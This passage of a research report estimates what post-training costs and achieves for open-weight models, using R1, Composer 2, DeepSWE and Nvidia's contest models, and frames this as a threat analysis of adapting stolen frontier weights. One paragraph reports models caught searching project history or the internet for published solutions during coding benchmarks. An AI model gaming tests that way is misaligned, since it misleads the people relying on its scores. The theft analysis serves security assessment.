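DeepSeek's $294,000 figure is unusual in including the cost of some training data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company spent about 5,000 GPU-hours creating SFT examples. RL took 512 GPUs about 198 hours for R1-Zero, a preliminary version trained without any SFT, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which at $2 each accounts for the full $294,000. The figure therefore excludes DeepSeek's pilot experiments on a smaller model, which used different chips, and the work of the people who checked some of the examples by hand. It also excludes pretraining, for which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million. Someone who stole the pretrained weights would avoid that cost.

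The cost of failed and repeated runs is the hardest to find in published accounts, and Olmo 3 is the best source on it. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training, particularly RL, isn't developed enough to predict good settings, so they ran each stage several times and kept the best result. For SFT, they trained four copies of the model at different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the copy they kept cost about $18,000 and all four cost about $74,000. They then spent another 12 hours testing and merging checkpoints. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, needed only 18 hours for a full set of trials but took several days because the cluster kept failing. The first RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to similar failures. After the initial release, the team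 continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, at a cost of about $226,000.

The SFT trials and the long RL run together used about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000. Ettinger and colleagues calculate the cost of the whole project from the time its 1,024 GPUs were reserved, including any idle time. On that basis, the nine days of post-training cost about $440,000, and the later RL run brings the total to nearly $670,000. That total excludes the experiments the team ran to develop the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one.

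R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours and MiniMax-M1 used 258,000. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, citing an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives about 140,000 for the reasoning phase of Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The chips were not identical, but all three runs, each on a sizeable model, fall in the medium budget. Small-budget runs used either SFT on a few thousand traces or RL on a tiny model.

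The same analysis points to labour that estimates usually leave out, such as choosing the tasks, designing the rewards and working out a training strategy. Company accounts suggest that developers also spend more on experiments than on final runs. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs in January 2026 as part of their stock market listings. Epoch AI compared these costs with the estimated cost of the firms' published models and found that final training runs made up a minority of the spending at both, as at a third company. A thief who follows a published recipe can skip some of this exploration, but those recipes were tuned for other models.

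### Why two estimates of R1's cost disagree

DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1's reasoning phase when it released the model in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. In September, DeepSeek published its own figure, which was less than a third of that estimate.

Epoch AI estimated the compute from the number of tokens. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, so at 8 operations per active parameter for each token, the total is roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI converted this to dollars by assuming that the GPUs ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining. It was least certain about the number of questions and attempts, which it had taken from an earlier DeepSeek paper.

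Epoch AI's assumption of 65,536 attempts per step was far too high. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, around a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure. Yet its share of the bill was about $200,000, a fifth of the estimate, so each attempt must have cost about 20 times what Epoch AI assumed.

Longer attempts may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from generating text token by token, which uses far less of a GPU's capacity than pretraining does. If the average attempt really was 4,000 tokens long, R1-Zero's training used only about 1% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with the 23% Epoch AI calculated for pretraining. Epoch AI had considered about 5% and thought it unrealistically low.

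The two numbers are closer than they should be because one error in the estimate partly cancelled another. Anyone who predicts the cost of RL on a stolen model by counting tokens and assuming pretraining efficiency would underestimate it, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

### Longer answers and who pays for them

Training is only part of the cost of a reasoning model. Much of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers, and whoever runs it pays for those extra tokens with every answer.

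DeepSeek limited each of R1-Zero's attempts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the limit. Answer length and scores both jumped at that point. Near the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7% with no further training, but used 16 times as much compute.

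In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, uses Epoch AI data to compare a Claude model with its reasoning successor. RL improved the model only a little at the same answer length, but the reasoning model could also make good use of answers about 30 times longer, which contributed much more. Ord estimates that the first round of RL added about 1% to the cost of training a model, while getting the full benefit made it 30 times as expensive to run. Having more users doesn't lower the running cost per use, because each use needs its own long answer.

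Ord then used OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model to compare the returns to extra computing power in RL and at the time of use. Giving o1 100 times as much computing power at the time of use raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's later models fit the pattern, since ten times more RL helped about as much as letting the model write three times more. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL had looked cheap because developers had started with almost none, and that the cheap gains were nearly over.

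Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer answers, but disputes how long the added expense lasts. The price of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million in December. The newer model charges more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a yearly rate near the bottom of that range.

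Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, which rests on slopes taken from a few points in a company's charts. Better algorithms can change such slopes, and in one published comparison a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that RL enables models to do some tasks they could not have done before, however much they wrote. It acknowledges a weakness in its own case. Small models trained on a larger one's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the fall in prices may partly be an artefact of measuring with benchmarks.

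Ord's point is the stronger one for a thief, at least in the short run. Much of the fall in prices comes from developers releasing new models that reason more briefly or do the same work at a smaller size. Someone with a frozen copy benefits from better chips and better software for running it, but has to make the model itself more efficient alone. An adapter who spends a few hundred thousand dollars training a stolen base model to reason at length might then find that running it at scale costs more than the training did. A stolen model that already reasons at length is also expensive to run.

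### What the scores are worth now

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 94.6% of AIME 2025 without tools. VibeThinker's score of 74.4%, published three months later, was already behind the best models, which have since come close to solving every problem of this kind. A 30-problem test that these models nearly always get right can no longer distinguish between them or show gains from training them further.

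The scores are still good evidence about base models. A strong base model solved about 16% of AIME 2024 problems, and its developer raised that to about 80% for a twentieth of the cost of pretraining. Someone who stole a recent base checkpoint could probably do at least as well on a medium budget, because the checkpoint would be stronger and the recipes are now public.

The same money would do very little for a finished model, because R1's reasoning phase was very small compared with those of later models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for reasoning training on o3 as it had on o1 four months earlier. Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that RL on Grok 4 (July 2025) used about as much as pretraining. Training on this scale is probably less likely to have missed something in competition mathematics than in any other area. How far gains in mathematics extend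 to other kinds of work is a separate question.

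## How close to the best coding models has post-training brought open ones?

Software engineering is harder to check automatically than contest mathematics. A coding model works as an agent, reading files, running commands, editing code and looking at the results, often for dozens of turns. Its success can be judged only from the finished change, so each attempt in RL is a whole working session.

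The best-documented attempt by an outside company to bring an open-weight model up to the frontier in coding is Composer 2, released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor. On Cursor's own test, it scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was further behind on a public test, though the size of the gap depends on whose measurements one uses.

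### The model underneath

When Cursor announced Composer 2, it did not mention where the model came from. Within hours a developer found an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the service's responses, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

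Moonshot did not object. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks' hosted platform, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the host says Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the same company that suffered the October break-ins, spent several months helping Cursor with the infrastructure, and a thief would have to do without a supplier that gave this kind of help.

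Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, meaning its starting point. Moonshot had already post-trained the version it published, which could already work as a coding agent. Composer 2 is therefore evidence about adapting a finished model, although Kimi K2.5 was well behind the best coding models of its day.

### Continued pretraining on code

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model over two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor tested the models' knowledge of programming libraries, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted its private code. It deliberately ignored their scores as agents, because RL changes those abilities so much that the starting scores are a poor guide to the final ones. Kimi answered 83.2% of the library questions correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9%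 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better than Kimi on the other two tests, but Kimi was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

Cursor began with continued pretraining on a large mixture of data, most of it code. It spent most of this stage's computing power on passages of 32,000 tokens, then moved to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle long sessions, and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the amount of code was almost on the scale of pretraining. He said the model learned about libraries and common patterns in code during this stage. It did not learn to tell correct code from incorrect code until RL.

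To check whether this stage was worth the money, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies a small, a medium and a large amount of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, then put each through the same brief SFT and the same RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting code reached higher reward after the same number of RL steps.

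The experiment used only three copies of one model and measured reward during training, which is weaker evidence than a score on a separate test. It also doesn't show whether Cursor would have done better by spending the same money on more RL. But the direction of the result is consistent with what Kazakov and Javat suspected about mathematics, where RL did little for models that had seen too little text in pretraining. Someone adapting a model to a neglected programming language, for example, would have reason to train it on that language's code and manuals before RL.

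### Reinforcement learning inside the product

The second stage was RL on coding tasks in Cursor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it on tasks. The model could read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code or the web, as it would for a customer. Later in the run, Cursor increased the share of hard tasks. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, was concise, and followed good engineering practice. Training updated all the weights, not just a LoRA adapter.

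Cursor's algorithm resembles GRPO but leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which can turn a trivial difference into a large penalty. The change shows why a recipe from mathematics may need altering to work for coding. Suppose four attempts at a task all produce correct code, but the last is slightly clumsy and earns 0.98 instead of 1. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, so GRPO gives the clumsy attempt an advantage of −0.015 / 0.00866 = −1.73. A completely wrong attempt in a group with three correct ones gets the same penalty. Without the division, the clumsy attempt's advantage is just −0.015.

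Cursor also trained the model to spend its effort economically, by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and the constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 104 adds about 0.5. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on a short job than on a long one. Berkeley and DeepSeek had no comparable reason to limit effort in their mathematics runs, since they wanted the highest score.

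Long sessions are also difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When Composer 2 runs out of space, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Cursor included these summaries in RL and gave every token in the chain the final reward, so the model learned to write summaries that led to success. According to Cassano, this lets a model with room for 200,000 tokens work through millions.

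Once the model was good enough to release, its users became another source of training signal. Cassano described a process that looks for signs that customers were pleased or annoyed with an answer, updates the model, and ships a new version every few hours. He said this works only for a model people already want to use. A thief who kept a stolen model secret would have few users to learn from.

### The scores

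Cursor tested Composer 2 on CursorBench, its private set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench, as Cursor reports it | Terminal-Bench, developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting model | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GLM-5, another open-weight model | 42.7 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
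| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 75.1 |

The scores Cursor reports come from runs in its own harness, except the 58.0 for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor took that score from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

How much of the gap Cursor closed depends on the benchmark and on whose scores are used. On CursorBench, Composer 2 made up 25.3 of the 27.9 points between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, or 91%. On Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, it made up 14.4 of 19.2 points, or 75%. By the scores that Moonshot and OpenAI published for their own models, it made up 10.9 of 24.3 points, or 45%.

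The last figure is probably the fairest to OpenAI, since developers tune their models and harnesses to each other. GPT-5.4 lost 8.6 points when it ran in Cursor's harness, partly because OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks and Cursor counted them as failures. Composer 2, by contrast, had learned the tools it was tested with. This was intentional. Cassano said Cursor cares about software engineering only inside Cursor and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it.

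CursorBench has merits as a test. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, a public collection of bug reports from open-source projects. The requests are short and vague, as real ones tend to be. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor's Lee Robinson (2026) says that most of the tasks come from Cursor's own code, which the company keeps out of training. But a company that designs the test, the harness and the training tasks around the same customers will do well on the test, even if nobody cheats. A 25-point gain on CursorBench therefore doesn't imply a 25-point gain elsewhere, and Cursor acknowledges that Composer 2 did about as well as Kimi K2.5 on one version of SWE-bench.

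On Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, GLM-5 came within 2.1 points of Composer 2 without any adaptation by Cursor. Composer 1, an earlier adaptation from October 2025, scored 38.0 on CursorBench. Three months later, the unadapted Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and beat Composer 1 on both public tests. Newer models, including free ones, are therefore likely to catch up with an expensively adapted model within months.

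The harness effect suggests one way post-training could still improve a finished frontier model. A thief would probably run the model outside the developer's own software, where it might lose several points, as GPT-5.4 did. RL in the new harness could plausibly recover some of that loss.

### A quarter of the compute

After the Kimi connection came out, Robinson posted an estimate that the base accounted for "only ~1/4 of the compute" and Cursor's own training for the rest, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim because most RL is separate from pretraining. Cursor's technical report gives no share. Robinson's estimate is first-hand, but he published no calculation and was defending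 his company against the charge of relabelling someone else's model.

If he was right, Cursor used three times as much computing power on Kimi K2.5 as had gone into making it. Cursor has not said what this cost. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, estimates that Moonshot trained the model for about $8.8 million, which would put Cursor's part at about $26 million. Nobody has verified the estimate, but the order of magnitude is believable, because DeepSeek spent about $6 million pretraining a model with a similar number of active parameters, and three times that is $18 million. Even if the true cost were a tenth of $26 million, Composer 2 would still belong in the large-budget band.

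Another rough estimate supports the same conclusion. Cassano said that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 of them for 50 hours costs $1 million.

Composer 2 had a much larger budget than the $8,000 and $300,000 runs on mathematics. A well-funded company spent more on its post-training and continued pretraining than the original developer had spent on the whole model. A state could do this with a stolen model, but a criminal group could not easily do so.

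### Composer 2.5 and its successor

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, again starting from Kimi K2.5. Cursor stated that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL, which is about 5.7 times the 15% left for Moonshot's part. For Composer 2, the ratio was about three. If Cursor counted the same way both times, it nearly doubled its own training compute within two months of releasing Composer 2.

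Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to larger-scale training, harder tasks (including 25 times as many synthetic ones), and a new method called targeted textual feedback. The method addresses a weakness of RL in long sessions, where a single reward at the end gives little indication of which of several hundred steps went wrong, and one mistaken step may hardly affect the reward. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how likely the same model would be to write each next token with the hint in view. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with the hint, for that step alone.

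This is a form of learning from a teacher, where the teacher is the same model with better information. A thief with a finished frontier model could therefore use this method without a stronger model. Somebody still has to notice the mistake and write a useful hint, and the hint can bring out only what the model can do once told.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1 of CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings, and 61.6% and 59.2% at their default settings. Cursor's model had therefore stayed just behind the leaders as they improved. It cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting in Claude Code. These are prices to customers, so they reflect business decisions as well as computing costs. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches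 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, up from 73.7% for Composer 2.

Those CursorBench and SWE-bench figures come from Cursor. Independent results seem to have been less favourable. Robinson said some public evaluations had gone better than his team expected, but he called the gain on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, "a pretty modest jump". He also warned about public coding tests in general, because Cursor had caught its own and other companies' models searching a project's history or the internet for published solutions. He added that small changes to the test set-up had noticeably changed the scores.

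Cursor's next step suggests the limits of post-training open models. Robinson reports that Cursor wanted a much larger and smarter model, control over every part of training, and data from outside coding, and concluded that it had to pretrain a model itself. It partnered with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, which has since bought Cursor's parent company. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* describes a model about the size of the leading closed ones, trained from scratch with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. The successor may have come out under the name Grok, SpaceXAI's model family, since an early November 2026 copy of Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok among its models and no longer lists Composer.

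Cursor had pushed the open model furthest, but after two rounds it decided that the starting point was holding it back. Someone adapting a stolen frontier model would not have that particular problem, because they would start from a larger model with broader knowledge. If the stolen copy had already been post-trained, it would also include much of the RL that Cursor had to pay for.

### What a smaller team has managed

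The clearest small-scale comparison is DeepSWE, from July 2025. The Berkeley group behind DeepScaleR made it with Together AI, which rents out computing power. They trained Qwen3-32B, a finished Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, with RL alone on about 4,500 tasks from real code repositories. The run used 64 GPUs for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $18,000, near the bottom of the medium band. As usual, this excludes trial runs, and here it also excludes the ordinary computers that ran the model's code.

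DeepSWE was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that people had checked for fairness. The starting model solved about 23% of them. DeepSWE solved 42.2% with one attempt per task, averaged over 16 runs. When the team let it make 16 attempts per task and used other models and tests to choose among the results, the score rose to 59%, at many times the running cost.

GPT-5, released a month later, scored 74.9% on the same test. By that measure, DeepSWE's RL closed a little over a third of the gap to the frontier, for perhaps a thousandth of what Cursor later spent. The comparison is loose because each team ran its model in its own harness. OpenAI also stopped reporting the benchmark after finding that frontier models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory, which makes the higher scores more doubtful.

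A small team got almost as far with SFT. SWE-smith (2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. This approach again depends on a stronger teacher.

DeepSWE's method would not necessarily cost 30 times as much on a model 30 times the size. Kimi K2.5 has as many active parameters as Qwen3-32B has in total, so the arithmetic per token is similar, although the machines must hold a trillion parameters in memory. A run with DeepSWE's number of attempts on a model of Kimi's size might stay within the medium budget, if the team could get such a large model to train.

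Cassano described RL as having two phases. At first the model improves very quickly, mainly because it learns to always try to write correct code rather than merely typical code. After that, each further improvement takes a great deal of compute. He offered this as a personal theory, without evidence, but it fits both cases. DeepSWE could make fast progress because Alibaba had done little training on this kind of task. A finished frontier model has already been through the quick phase, so a thief who spent $18,000 on more RL would improve it very little.

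## Does post-training create new ability or bring out what the model already has?

Cassano's theory implies that the same post-training should help a weak model far more than a strong one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, published in September 2026 by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia, comes close to testing this. They trained two of the company's open-weight models for programming contests. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active.

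Both models learned by SFT from reasoning traces that the same teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote for 22,000 contest problems. Nano trained on 1.2 million traces three times and then had a round of RL. Ultra trained on about 478,000 traces once and had no RL. The researchers kept the test problems out of the training data. They tested the models on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students that gives partial credit; the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams; and LiveCodeBench Pro, a larger collection of hard contest problems. The scores below are percentages for a single attempt at each problem.

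| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before this training | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano after SFT | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| Nano after SFT and RL | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, before this training | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra after SFT | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |

SFT raised Nano's IOI score by 25 points and Ultra's by about 5. The comparison slightly disadvantages Ultra, which was trained on less than a seventh as many examples. Ultra still scored higher than Nano on all three tests, so a strong starting point mattered more than long training.

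RL added only 1.8 points to Nano's IOI score. When the researchers ran RL on Nano without SFT first, 30 training steps took it from 21.7% to 24.9%, and they concluded that RL could not replace the teacher's examples on their small budget. The checkpoint they kept came after 39 steps of 1,024 attempts each, about 40,000 in total, which is less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and received a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. A short RL run therefore adds little after good SFT, but the experiment doesn't show what a long one would add.

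### How much depends on the teacher

A second experiment suggests that Ultra's gain was small because of its teacher, not because a strong model has little left to learn. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scores 66.0% on IOI 2025, well above DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training Ultra on GLM-5.2's traces raised its score from 45.5% to 59.4%, a gain of 13.9 points, compared with 5.2 points from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's traces.

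The gains look more alike when measured as shares of the gap between student and teacher. Nano closed 74% of its gap to DeepSeek-V4-Flash through SFT. Ultra closed 53% of its gap to the same teacher and 68% of its gap to GLM-5.2. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers chose GLM-5.2 partly because of its results on IOI 2025, so the 59.4% may be slightly inflated. Ultra's training also began from a checkpoint that had been through RL for reasoning. If that isn't the version that scored 45.5%, some of the gain came before the contest training.

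The LiveCodeBench Pro results suggest that a teacher doesn't have to be stronger than its student. After SFT alone, Nano scored 70.7% against its teacher's 69.5%. Ultra was already ahead of the teacher at 72.6% and still rose to 74.5%. On IOI and ICPC, both students stayed below the teacher. Ficek and colleagues don't explain the difference, but in some of the traces the teacher improves an earlier solution, and hard problems got more traces than easy ones. The examples could therefore be better than the teacher's first attempts. A teacher with a lower average score may also be better than its student at some kinds of problem.

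### The IOI 2026 result

The researchers then had the GLM-trained Ultra attempt IOI 2026 unofficially during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 and the best human contestant's score of 498.27. The system followed the contestants' limits on time and submissions (50 per problem) and had no internet access, but the organisers did not supervise the run.

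Much of this score came from the computing power used while the model solved the problems. For each problem, the model wrote 200 candidate programs. Software grouped similar ones and submitted ten varied candidates to the contest's grader, which returned a score for each part of the problem. The model saw those scores and some of the earlier programs when it wrote the next 200. After four rounds, it wrote 1,000 candidates for the fifth, for a total of 1,800 per problem and 10,800 for the whole contest. This used up to 760 GPUs.

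Ficek and colleagues report one-attempt scores for the IOI 2025 problems but not for 2026. On the 2025 problems, the Ultra model trained on DeepSeek's traces scored 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds of search, so the search contributed about two-fifths of the final score. Training raised Nano's score from 130 to 291, and the search raised it to 468. On the 2026 problems, five later runs with the team's standard search averaged 521.7 points (range 495.0 to 545.8), so the enlarged final round in the live attempt may have added nothing.

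The search depends on a grader that shows the model which parts of a problem it has solved. Programming contests have one, but most work a thief might want done does not.

### What follows for a stolen frontier model

Nvidia's results suggest that a stolen frontier model would gain less than Ultra did, because it starts out more capable and nobody has a stronger model to teach it. This is probably right for the skills that every developer trains hardest, but there are three reasons not to overgeneralize.

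The best model overall can still trail a competitor in a particular field. A thief who holds one company's model can buy access to another's and train on its answers, though those answers would usually leave out the hidden reasoning. Ultra also gained 1.9 points from a teacher that scored lower than it did on LiveCodeBench Pro, although that is a small gain for 478,000 traces.

The stolen model's own best attempts could also serve as training examples, because a model that picks the best of 1,000 attempts with a grader's help is much stronger than the same model answering once. Nvidia did not try this with Ultra, and it works only where an automatic check can identify good answers.

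RL is the other method that works without a teacher. If it creates new ability, a thief with enough money could use it to make a stolen model more capable than its developer did. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining sets the limit, and the developer may already have come close to it.

### The case that RL only selects

The best-known evidence that RL adds nothing new comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They compared models before and after RL, giving each as many as 256 attempts at a problem and sometimes more. Their main comparisons used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt (pass@1), but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number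 of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, the model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 16%. With 128 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@128 is 96%. If RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@128 drops to 50%. The model is now much more useful to anyone who asks once, although it can solve only one of the two problems.

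Yue and colleagues also watched this happen during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. To see whether the RL-trained model's solutions were new, they measured perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution y, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the problem x and the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. The RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, so the base model could easily have written them itself. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

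A model can pass such tests by lucky guessing. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. They could judge the reasoning for six AIME problems that the base model had rarely solved, and it had written at least one sound solution to five of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a set of tests.

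More recent studies of small models reach the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that RL mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible to the model, though the rare cases where it promotes an unlikely token may still matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes a model's final choice of output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

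A thief with a base checkpoint could gain a lot from RL even if it only makes the model better at selecting among answers it can already produce. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Whether RL also adds new ability matters more for a finished model, which has less of that gap left to close.

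### ReasonMaxxer

In May 2026, Akgül and colleagues extended the selection view. They reasoned that if RL only makes a model choose better among its own options, a much simpler procedure might achieve the same result.

They first measured what RL had changed in four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They had the original model write solutions to mathematics problems and checked, at every position, whether the RL-trained version would have preferred a different next token. It did at 1% to 4% of positions. The token that it preferred was usually the original model's second choice and almost always among its top five. (The text of the paper reports no exceptions, but its own results list them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.)

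The changes fell mostly where the original model was unsure. The usual measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. H is 0 when one token has probability 1, and about 1.39 when four tokens each have probability 1/4. Positions that RL had changed had roughly 8 to 13 times the entropy of the others.

To test whether these few changes accounted for the improvement, the researchers replaced the original model's token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two disagreed, then let the original continue. The result necessarily matched the RL-trained model's score exactly, because both models always took their most likely token, so the replacements reproduced the RL-trained model's answer word for word. A more informative test made the replacements only where entropy was high. This matched the RL-trained model's score in one of the four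 pairs, came close in another, and recovered part of the gain in the other two.

ReasonMaxxer, the training method that they built on these findings, works as follows:

1. The original model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. The method keeps 50 problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, which gives 1,000 attempts to train on.
2. Software marks the tokens in those attempts where the original model's entropy was above a threshold. These are typically a few percent of all tokens.
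3. A rank-32 LoRA trains on the attempts once. At marked tokens, training makes the choices in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, with the same advantage formula as GRPO. At all other tokens, it penalises any drift from the original model.

Most of ReasonMaxxer's saving comes from generating attempts only once, whereas RL has to generate new ones after every update. The penalty for wrong choices also improves accuracy. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only on correct attempts raised the score on 500 MATH problems from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%.

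Training with ReasonMaxxer cost $4 to $8 for models with up to 7 billion parameters and $25 for one with 32 billion. Akgül and colleagues compared it with RL runs that cost between $42 and $103,000, though the highest figures are their estimates from published training scripts. ReasonMaxxer raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.3% to 44.0%, compared with 43.6% after the $103,000 RL run.

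However, the RL runs that ReasonMaxxer matched were fairly weak. Its best score on AIME 2024 with any model was 19.2%, while VibeThinker reached 80.3% with only 1.5 billion parameters. The test conditions also seem to have held back models that reason at length. DeepScaleR scored only 7.5% on AIME 2024 in these tests, but Xu and colleagues list it at 31.5% on AIME 2025. This may be partly because the prompt for that model family asked for a concise solution. ReasonMaxxer has therefore matched RL only where the gains were small, and has not reproduced the large gains that come with long reasoning.

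All the evidence for ReasonMaxxer comes from mathematics and from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The method would probably do little for a finished frontier model, because the developer's own RL should have settled many of the uncertain choices that the method targets.

### When selection amounts to a new ability

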